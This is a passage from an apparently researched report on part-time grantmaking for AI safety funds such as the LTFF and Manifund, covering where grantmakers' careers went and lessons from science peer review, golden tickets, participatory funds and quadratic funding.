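| Moved to another research or technical job | Hubinger, Larsen, Toner | Abramovitch, Becker |
| Went to run an organization or program | Gleave | Araujo, Aschenbrenner, Weinberg |
| Went to graduate school | None | Freeman |
| Unclear | Chan, Collier, Eth, Fallshaw, Kagan, Langosco, Wage, Zhu | Kleinwaks, Suzman |

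That makes 31 different people. Three already worked full-time in grantmaking, and the later careers of ten are unclear. Of the other 18, two took a full-time grantmaking job. Even if all ten people whose careers are unclear had also taken one, the total would be 12 out of 28.

The regrantors with the largest budgets changed jobs least. Four of the five still lead the same nonprofit or work for the same AI company. The fifth, Leopold Aschenbrenner, was at OpenAI when he became a regrantor and later founded a hedge fund rather than becoming a grantmaker. The fund had more than $1.5 billion under management by October 2025, according to *The AI investing boom gets its posterboy* (Garfinkle, 2025). Manifund would like him back, partly because choosing investments is similar to choosing grants.

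People with smaller budgets changed jobs more often. Marcus Abramovitch ran a cryptocurrency fund and is now a statistician at Mechanize. Rachel Weinberg founded a conference called The Curve and is a senior program manager at Constellation. Renan Araujo went from managing research at Rethink Priorities to directing programs at another think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

### The two who made the move

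Asya Bergal was a researcher at AI Impacts when she joined the LTFF in June 2020. She later took a job at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) while continuing to work for the fund. This sequence is consistent with fund work leading to a full-time grantmaking job, but it doesn't show that Open Philanthropy hired her because of the fund.

Linchuan Zhang's case is clearer. In 2021 EA Funds created temporary guest manager positions, partly, it said, to build "a bank of strong candidates" for permanent positions. Zhang became a guest manager in 2022 while working full-time at Rethink Priorities, then became a permanent manager, and EA Funds later listed Zhang as an employee. The scheme was meant to work this way, though the job it led to was at EA Funds itself. By 2026 Zhang had left for a visiting post at Forethought.

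### People who had the job first

Nick Beckstead was a program officer at Open Philanthropy when he started running the LTFF in 2017. Caleb Parikh already ran EA Funds full-time when he took over the LTFF from Bergal. Austin Chen founded Manifund and then gave himself a regranting budget. Helen Toner's case is less clear, because she had worked at Open Philanthropy before joining the committee, but as a research analyst. She later went to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

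In more recent examples, the grantmaking job also came before the part-time role. Aidan O'Gara was making grants at Longview Philanthropy before Manifund offered him a budget in 2025. Lowe Lundin had led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation before becoming head of the Transformative AI Fund and a part-time evaluator for Lightcone Commons. Both would appear on a list of part-time grantmakers with full-time grantmaking jobs, but their part-time roles did not help them get those jobs.

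Some people move from full-time to part-time. Parikh is now a part-time adviser and evaluator. Matt Putz left a grantmaking job at Coefficient to join METR, and both he and Zhang are on Manifund's list of people it would like as regrantors. A small budget lets such people keep using what they learned as professional grantmakers.

Others become full-time grantmakers, apparently without doing it part-time first. Oscar Delaney was a strategy researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and now makes AI policy grants at Macroscopic. Manifund's profile of Delaney mentions no earlier grantmaking.

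### What the role teaches

LTFF managers got plenty of practice in turning down applications, since the fund left 615 unfunded in the year to March 2023. They also learned from one another, so they probably learned less once the committee stopped discussing most applications. Zhang wrote in 2022 that the most useful lessons came mainly from consulting senior grantmakers and other advisers, rather than from seeing how Zhang's own grants turned out. This makes sense because a new grantmaker may wait years for results.

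Bergal applied lessons from the fund to her other job, at Open Philanthropy. Reading the fund's applications gave her a better idea of what people in the field wanted to do. She also said that working at the fund had led her to push her Open Philanthropy team to move faster, simplify its grantmaking systems and look into some areas sooner.

Regrantors get less practice. According to Manifund's review of 2023, its 16 regrantors initiated 16 grants that year. They supported more projects that others had found. But they had no duty to answer everyone who applied, so they could avoid most of the refusals that take up a professional grantmaker's time.

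Joel Becker, writing online as joel bkr, said he had deliberately spent more time on the role than he might otherwise endorse, because it was fun and "seemed like good skills-building". He guessed that a similar process would have taken about 59 hours without the extra time. *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor* lists his grants to eight projects, worth about $51,000 in all. He had expected his large professional network to give him an edge, but a fairly cheap trial, with a budget of about $50,000, led him to conclude that he had been "pretty wrong" about that.

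Making these small grants is still very different from working at a foundation. Coefficient expects a new AI grantmaker to direct $30 million or more in a year, nearly 600 times what Becker gave to those eight projects. Someone who has learned to spot a researcher who needs $7,000 may not know how to negotiate a three-year budget or judge whether an organization can double its staff.

Regranting may be better preparation for finding projects. *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* (2026) advises new grantmakers to spend most of their effort finding or creating excellent projects, rather than steering merely good ones. A regrantor who calls researchers and persuades them to apply practises this, while an LTFF manager with a long queue of applications had little time for it.

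### What an employer can see

Chen said in 2023 that one goal of Manifund's program was to let people without grantmaking experience build a track record while the stakes were small. Weinberg, one of these beginners, wrote at the time that she was not qualified to be a grantmaker, in the sense that "I would not be hired as one in another context".

An employer considering a regrantor for a job can read about that person's grants and the reasons for them. In its form, Manifund also asks for the regrantor's main reservations, how they decided the amount, and any conflicts of interest. In a write-up of a grant to Epoch AI, the regrantor warned that the project was a pilot and might not work, and said the amount was based on a proposed budget. The employer could compare these comments with what happened later.

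The record leaves out the projects a regrantor turned down, so an employer can't tell whether the person overlooked something better or refused something that later succeeded. A candidate could keep private notes of a sentence or two on each refusal and show an employer a sample with the applicants' names removed.

LTFF managers see each other's scores, arguments and rejections, but the public database doesn't show which manager backed a grant. An employer can therefore learn more from a co-manager's reference than from a regrantor's public page, provided the employer knows and trusts the co-manager. This works well in a small field, but it favours candidates who are already well connected.

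So far, a good record has mostly led to a bigger part-time role. In summer 2023 Manifund raised Abramovitch's and Hubinger's budgets by $50,000 each because it liked their early grants, according to its *What we're funding (weeks 2-4)*. Hubinger still works at Anthropic. Abramovitch leads the Falcon Fund, which Manifund launched in April 2026. The fund offers $500,000, mainly in grants of $25,000 to $150,000, and had made five grants worth $140,000 by late September.

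### What employers ask for

The Transformative AI Fund's advertisement for an associate program officer is the most useful recent example. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* says the fund cared most about "agency and knowledge of the field", with agency meaning taking initiative without being asked. Grantmaking experience was not one of these top two criteria.

Part-time grantmaking is useful evidence that someone could do a full-time grantmaking job, but it is far from the only kind. A regrantor can show initiative by finding a project before anyone else, and knowledge through a good write-up. A researcher can show the same qualities by starting a new project and publishing strong opinions about the field.

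Experience may matter more for senior posts. Lundin had not been an LTFF manager, but he had spent time at Astralis, led the donor group Meta Charity Funders, founded an organization and worked on AI in venture capital. It's hard to say which part of this background mattered most.

EA Funds' recruitment in 2021 shows how much the skills for part-time and full-time grantmaking overlap. EA Funds asked committee candidates to evaluate a grant and propose ways to find new ones, and candidates for chair also had to set out a strategy. Instead of taking the tests, applicants could submit existing work, such as a sample from an application to Open Philanthropy, so the same piece of writing could support an application for a volunteer seat or a salaried job. This option also suggests that some people sought the full-time job first.

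Part-time grantmakers who wanted a full-time job had few vacancies to apply for in late 2026. According to Manifund, the OpenAI Foundation was hiring two program officers for its AI resilience work, and CEA was looking for someone to run its EA Infrastructure Fund. Coefficient, Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis listed no open roles, though all four accepted general applications or expressions of interest.

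Few people moved into full-time grantmaking in earlier years, even though EA Funds struggled to recruit and Coefficient was calling for more grantmakers, so a shortage of vacancies can't fully explain it. Manifund offered a better explanation in 2025, which was that program officers are hard to find because people who know enough to do the job could do the research or policy work themselves. Regranting lets these people keep their jobs, so it tends to attract those who don't want to leave them.

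One former LTFF manager left because of work on the board of Effective Ventures after FTX collapsed. The manager later decided not to return because they had become sceptical of a system that moved money mainly within existing social circles with little supervision.

### Does regranting develop people?

In its appeal for 2026, Manifund says that regranting "helps find, empower, and upskill regrantors". Its example is Becker, who joined METR two years after becoming a regrantor and has since moved to Anthropic. Manifund claims only that some regrantors went on to jobs in AI safety, as Becker did. But Becker is not a professional grantmaker, so this example is not evidence that regranting will supply foundations with staff.

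Even the broader claim is hard to establish from Becker's career. His early Manifund profile described his work as "quantitatively evaluating AI capabilities and risks", which is close to what METR does. He may have met useful people or improved his judgement through his grants, but his research is a simpler explanation for why he got the job.

The same problem affects most of the group. Gleave was finishing a doctorate at Berkeley while he was an LTFF manager, and already had the technical training he would need to lead FAR AI, which he co-founded. Ryan Kidd was already co-director of MATS when he became a regrantor, and is now its chief executive. Manifund also picks people because they have succeeded at something else. Three of its 2025 regrantors, Marius Hobbhahn, Lisa Thiergart and Tamay Besiroglu, first came into contact with Manifund through grants for their own work or organizations,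 so their regranting budgets were closer to a reward than a first step.

EA Funds has some direct evidence that it was selecting able people. In its 2021 recruitment, candidates recommended by its own contacts did substantially better on anonymized tests than those recommended by other candidates or community members. People who already have both talent and good contacts will tend to get good jobs whether or not they spend a few hours a month making grants.

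A fairer test, which neither Manifund nor EA Funds appears to have run, would compare people who got the role with people who nearly did. Manifund approved four applicants in 2023, including Becker and Kidd, and put many other promising candidates on a waiting list. EA Funds received 66 applications from new candidates for three of its funds in 2021, and all three permanent LTFF seats went to people who were already on the committee. If the waitlisted and rejected candidates have since found similar jobs at a similar rate, the role probably made little difference to careers.

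## What do volunteer and participatory grantmakers in other fields show?

AI safety funders have hardly tested their part-time grantmakers. Science agencies have relied on similar people for decades, and researchers have measured how well they do.

### How a science panel works

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) sends each grant application to a panel called a study section. Its members are mostly university scientists who also apply for such grants. NIH (2026) describes the steps:

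1. At least three members write critiques of the application and score its likely impact from 1 to 9, where 1 is best.
2. The panel normally discusses the half of its applications with the best average scores.
3. After the discussion, every member gives a final score, including those who did not write a critique. The NIH averages these scores.
4. NIH staff weigh the scores against the agency's priorities and propose which applications to fund. The agency's leaders decide.

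NIH peer review is overloaded too. The NIH reviewed a record 33,640 applications for its May 2026 funding decisions and already had more than 35,000 for January 2027. According to NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026), most panels now discuss only 30% to 35% of applications, and the middle third can be funded without discussion. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) also discussed applications less as it received more of them.

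In August 2026 the NIH proposed to stop releasing the final scores of grant applications, even to its own staff. Staff would learn only whether an application was in the top quarter, was in the second quarter or was not discussed. One reason the NIH gave was that scores are "estimates with imperfect discriminative ability".

### How far reviewers agree

Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, copied the NIH review process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. They found no agreement about which applications were better. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement among the reviewers' first scores was 0.08, according to slides by two of the researchers, Carnes and Pier (2017), *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*. Discussion raised agreement within a panel to 0.67, but agreement between panels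 fell to −0.05 because each panel reached a different consensus.

This should worry speculators at the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), whose budgets depend on what one group of recommenders thinks of their grants. A speculator whose budget gets a small refill may have chosen grants badly, or may have been judged by a group that happened to settle on other favourites.

The NIH had eventually funded all 25 applications in the experiment, as Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding* explains. This made it a hard test of agreement, because reviewers agree more easily when some applications are plainly bad. But a larger experiment, in which 412 scientists judged 48 applications, half of them unfunded, also found low agreement.

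Part of the problem was that reviewers used the scoring scale differently. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* found that individual reviewers were consistent, but differed from one another in how many weaknesses it took to lower a score. The LTFF's averaging was open to this problem, while the S-process largely avoids it by relying on each recommender's own ranking.

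The largest recent study used ordinary reviews instead of an experiment. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. They estimated *reliability*, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications. For a single review it ranged from 0.18 to 0.29. If one review has reliability *r*, the average of *k* independent reviews has reliability

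*k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*).

The table applies this formula to the figure for the Norwegian Research Council, 0.23.

| Scorers | Reliability of the average | Nearest case in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | A regrantor |
| 2 | 0.37 | An LTFF manager and the chair, 2023 |
| 5 | 0.60 | The LTFF's whole committee, 2020 |
| 11 | 0.77 | None that averages scores |

Researchers often treat 0.75 as the minimum for good reliability. To reach it, the Norwegian funders would have needed 8 to 14 reviewers per application, more than any AI safety fund could afford for a $10,000 grant.

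The figures apply best to funds like the LTFF, whose managers scored a queue of applications from strangers. They apply less well to regrantors. Rob Long's regrantor knew things about Long's plans that other people did not, so a low score from someone else would not have shown that the grant was a mistake. High reliability also doesn't show that a panel's scores are correct, because it measures only agreement.

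Hesselberg and colleagues expected subject specialists to agree more than ordinary panel members, but they disagreed roughly 15% more. Reviewers who had to study an application in depth disagreed roughly 6% less. The specialists may have received harder applications, which could explain some of the difference. Still, these results are a reason to give reviewers more time before looking for better reviewers. Very little of the disagreement came from individual reviewers who consistently differed from the rest.

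### Do the scores predict anything?

The economists Li and Agha linked review scores to the results of more than 130,000 NIH grants made from 1980 to 2008. Among funded grants, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer follow-on patents. These differences remained after they controlled for the applicants' earlier publications and grants.

A reanalysis, *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (2016), was less encouraging. Gigerenzer, Allen and colleagues (2025) report in *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* that the scores identified the top 2% of applications but gave almost no information about those between 2% and 20%. When two grants from the best-scoring 20% were compared, the more productive one had the better score about 54% of the time, while chance would give 50%. The NIH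 and similar agencies usually set their funding cutoff between the top 10% and the top 20%.

Both analyses cover only funded grants, so they can't show how well panels reject bad applications. Panels are probably better at that. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (2016), pairs of reviewers agreed on 81% to 82% of weaker applications but only 33% to 35% of the best ones. Chance explains some of this gap, since two reviewers who reject most of what they read will often reject the same applications.

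A 2009 US stimulus law happened to provide a better test of the funding cutoff. It gave the NIH's heart, lung and blood institute extra money, which the institute used to fund 165 grants that had missed the cutoff. Their citation impact per dollar was not clearly different from that of 458 grants that had made it, according to a summary in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026).

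LTFF managers similarly told a reader that the grants they narrowly accepted looked much like those they narrowly rejected. The medical evidence supports this, and suggests that a fund shouldn't spend hours on close calls. It can't show whether AI safety scores predict results, because few of the field's grants produce anything as easy to count as a citation. Policy advice, a training course or a plan that a company quietly adopts may never be cited.

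Research funding in science also shows that the money grantees raise later can be a misleading measure of success. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* (2026) compared winners and losers of British awards, adjusting for differences between them. The winners later received considerably more research income, but the study found no difference in publications or citations. Winning one grant helped researchers win others, so Manifund could have mistaken this effect for success when it valued its Timaeus grant by the money that followed.

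### Who bears the cost?

In 2012 Australian researchers sent 3,727 proposals to the country's main medical research funder, which rejected 79% of them. *On the time spent preparing grant proposals* (Herbert, Barnett and colleagues, 2013) surveyed 285 of the applicants before they knew the results. Proposals took an average of 34 working days each. The full set took about 550 years of work, worth AU$66 million, which was equal to 14% of the funder's budget.

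Spending more time on a proposal did not raise an applicant's chance of success. Applicants with several proposals also couldn't predict which would win, as their rankings showed no agreement with the panels' decisions. The proposals were 80 to 120 pages long, though Herbert and colleagues thought the key science took up only nine.

When the Australian funder shortened its application form, applicants spent longer on average, and their total time rose to 614 working years. They may have spent as much time as they thought the grant was worth. An SFF recommender complained that SFF's long application form deters good projects. A shorter form might attract people who would otherwise not have started an application, but the Australian case is a reason to doubt that it would save applicants much time.

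Pollitt, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *The costs and benefits of research grant funding peer review*, surveyed people involved in four British funding schemes and found that applicants bore 89% of the cost, far more than reviewers. Reviewers spent a median of five hours on an application, and panel members spent about 33 hours preparing for a meeting. Only 11% of the people contacted replied, so the estimates could be off if busy or angry people were more likely to answer.

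The study divides the cost of an application by the amount requested, then by the success rate to account for failed applications. British applications cost about 3% of the amount requested, but fewer than one in four succeeded, so the process cost 13% of the money awarded.

The same calculation gives very different results for two AI safety funders, assuming an application takes four hours and an hour is worth $50. At the LTFF in the year to March 2023, about 30% of applications succeeded and the average grant was $43,000, so applicants used about 1.6 cents' worth of time for each dollar awarded. In the grantmaking.ai round of July 2026, 5.7% succeeded and grants averaged $30,000, so the figure was about 12 cents. A fund with a very short form can waste as much of its applicants' time per dollar awarded as a British research council if it rejects nearly everyone.

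SFF recommenders have less time for each application than British panelists do. A recommender who works the suggested 30 hours has about as much time as a panelist spends preparing, but has to cover more than 200 applications. The panelist can also read reports from outside reviewers who spent five hours on each.

### Golden tickets

Some science funders let a single reviewer overrule the panel. Since 2017, each reviewer in the Villum Experiment, run by a private Danish foundation, has had one "golden ticket", a vote that guarantees funding for a proposal. The US National Science Foundation has proposed testing golden tickets in its budget request for 2027. Supporters argue that averaging reviewers' scores favours proposals nobody dislikes over those that one reviewer loves.

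Reviewers seem to give risky proposals worse scores. In *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* (2024), 605 reviewers scored short assessments of invented proposals on the NIH scale, where lower is better. The safe version averaged 1.95, close to "outstanding". A version with a risky approach averaged 3.49, and one that also had a risky investigator averaged 4.03. Reviewers also disagreed more about the risky versions, so a golden ticket would have more chances to change the outcome.

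Lone supporters are also common. In one Swiss funding call, 53 of 239 rejected proposals had at least one reviewer who would have funded them, according to Wang. It is harder to tell whether those reviewers are right.

Wang tested this with 10,625 papers that a leading machine-learning conference rejected between 2017 and 2024. The reviewers' scores are public, and many of the papers were later published elsewhere and cited. Wang asked which papers the conference should have accepted if it had 10% more places, and compared several rules for choosing them with a lottery.

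| Rule for choosing among rejected papers | Citation percentile compared with a lottery | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average score | +6.6 points | 4.1 to 8.7 |
| Highest single score | +5.6 points | 3.6 to 8.5 |
| Most disagreement | +1.9 points | −0.3 to 4.3 |
| One reviewer unusually keen, given the average | −1.1 points | −3.6 to 1.0 |

Wang found that a lone enthusiastic reviewer added no useful information beyond the average score. Among papers with the same average, those with a reviewer who thought them good enough to accept got about as many citations as those without one.

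This is the most relevant of the science studies for AI safety, because its subject is close to the field's technical work and it includes rejected papers. It weakens the case for choosing a grant because one person loves it and the rest do not. It is less evidence against the S-process as a whole, since picking by the highest single score did only about a point worse than picking by the average. Letting champions choose may therefore do little harm on ordinary projects, which often have several supporters.

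Nobody in the study used a real ticket, though. A reviewer with only one would save it for a case where they had special knowledge, and a high score doesn't show whether they had any. Wang also measured average citations, while donors who favour hits-based giving care about rare, enormous successes. About 30% of the rejected papers had no citation record that could be found, and these may include some of the oddest ideas.

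The funders themselves provide no better evidence. The published study of Villum's tickets covers grantees' views of risk but does not compare results. At ARPA-E, a US agency for energy research, program directors choose projects themselves and tend to prefer those that divide reviewers. Wang reports that this did not significantly reduce short-term performance, but the directors are employees who manage a whole portfolio, so they are more like Coefficient's staff than like regrantors.

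Villum's reviewers don't know who the applicants are and don't discuss proposals, according to *Gender Disparity in Funding Rates in Double-Blind Grant Peer Review* (Madsen, Mongeon and Schneider, 2025). This means they can't knowingly give a ticket to a friend, whereas a regrantor can knowingly fund one.

Funders must also choose when reviewers can use their tickets. Reviewers who wait until after the panel meets won't waste a ticket on a proposal that would have won anyway. But CoARA's *Wildcard in the review panel* warns that a reviewer may lose the nerve to back a risky project after hearing that everyone else dislikes it. The same could happen to Lightcone Commons' evaluators, because they can usually see one another's rankings.

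### When applicants do the judging

UK Research and Innovation, the main British public funder, has been trying *distributed peer review*, in which every applicant has to review some of the other applications. In the trial Stafford describes in *Distributed Peer Review*, each reviewer scored four or five proposals, and some were judging proposals for the first time. Comparing the results with another selection process showed how much funding decisions depend on luck.

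Having applicants review each other is attractive for AI safety because it supplies more reviewers. Three people handled the 581 applications to grantmaking.ai. If each applicant had reviewed five others, the round would have had 2,905 reviews. If the applicants had agreed with each other as much as the Norwegian reviewers did, each application's average score would have had a reliability of about 0.6, the same as a five-person committee's.

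But many applicants to that kind of round are newcomers, who may all miss the same flaw. They also compete for the same money, which can tempt them to mark each other down. A funder can reduce that temptation by splitting applicants into groups so that nobody scores a direct competitor, but this is hard in a field where a few dozen people work on some topics. Applicants with a sensitive idea, or one that others could copy, might also stay away.

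Self-organized funding goes further by eliminating applications and making every scientist a regrantor. In 2014 Johan Bollen and colleagues proposed giving every scientist the same basic sum each year and requiring them to pass on a fixed share of everything they receive to other scientists. With a basic sum of $100,000 and a share of one half, a scientist who received another $200,000 from colleagues would have $300,000, pass on $150,000 and keep the rest.

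People have discussed the idea much more than they have used it. Its first step would suit AI safety badly, because someone has to decide who counts as a researcher and gets the basic sum. The people who are hardest to classify are often the ones regrantors want to find. Scientists could also trade money with their friends unless the rules stopped them from funding close colleagues. In a small field, such rules would exclude many of the people whose work each scientist knows best.

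### Fast Grants

Fast Grants, one of the models for Manifund's program, is the best-known example of scientists giving money away quickly. The economist Tyler Cowen, the technology executive Patrick Collison and the scientist Patrick Hsu launched it in April 2020 to fund research on COVID-19. Applicants filled in a form that took less than half an hour, and a panel of about 20 scientists reviewed it. The organizers aimed to answer within 48 hours, and eventually gave more than $50 million to over 260 projects.

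When the organizers surveyed recipients, 64% said the work would not have happened without the grant. But people rarely tell a donor that they didn't need the money, and the organizers did not compare recipients with applicants who were turned down.

The program shows that a part-time panel can work quickly and at a large scale for a while, but it had advantages that AI safety funds lack. Most applicants already had laboratories and universities behind them, so reviewers could assume basic competence and institutions were already in place to use the money. Everyone also agreed on the problem, and many projects, such as a new test for the virus, would visibly work or fail within months. A pandemic also makes busy scientists willing to drop other work for a few weeks, whereas the LTFF asked its volunteers to keep going for years.

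### Sharing power

*Participatory grantmaking* gives people a say over grants that affect them. Like regranting, it moves decisions away from a foundation's staff, but its purpose is to share power, whereas a donor gives a regrantor a budget in the hope of better information. Sharing power would be a reason to involve these people even if the staff could choose equally good grants by themselves.

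The Disability Rights Fund, which began in 2008, supports organizations of disabled people in poorer countries. Disability activists sit with donors' representatives on the committee that recommends its grants. The activists know which local groups have members and which exist mainly on paper, so sharing power with them also gives the fund better information. Donors keep seats on the committee, which limits how much power they give up but may make them more willing to contribute.

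At FRIDA, a fund founded in 2010 for young feminist groups, applicants that pass an initial check read other applications from their own region and vote for the ones they think should win. This is distributed peer review, but FRIDA also wants the groups to learn about each other and help decide what their movement needs. Small groups with little money have to spend time reading proposals, and most of them may still lose.

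Evaluations of participatory funds tend to cover whether members felt heard, whether grantees trust the fund and how grantees used the money. Those are sensible questions for a fund that wants to share power. No study appears to compare either fund's grantees with similar groups chosen by ordinary staff, so AI safety donors can't learn from these evaluations whether participation leads to better choices.

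It isn't obvious who the participants would be in AI safety. Disabled people have organizations that can speak for them, but a project to prevent a global catastrophe affects nearly everyone, and most people have never heard of it. Participatory grantmaking works better for narrower decisions, such as which training programs to fund. Former students could help choose these because they know which ones taught them something. The SFF's Fairness Track shares less power than that, because the fund and its donors choose the recommenders.

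In 2024, Manifund tried something closer to a public vote with EA Community Choice, a $200,000 round for projects serving the effective altruism community. Half the money went to community members, who each got between $100 and $800 to give away. The other half was a matching pool that Manifund divided by *quadratic funding*, a formula that favors projects with many supporters. The formula adds up the square roots of a project's gifts and squares the total, so ten gifts of $10 count as $1,000, while one gift of $100 counts as $100. The organizer then scales the matches to fit the pool.

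The formula makes it harder for one rich enthusiast to decide a result, while a regranting budget does the opposite. The formula also gives people a reason to recruit friends. The rules let participants fund their own projects. Most gave themselves nothing, but a few gave themselves everything they had.

One participant had $600 to allocate and spent three evenings choosing projects with a partner. They were surprised by how often they disagreed, and thought their choices mattered more as a signal of support than as money. They had fun and wanted to do it again. If each evening took two hours, the pair spent 12 hours between them and allocated $50 per hour of work, compared with about $175,000 for an SFF recommender. At the pair's rate, allocating $10 million would take 200,000 hours.
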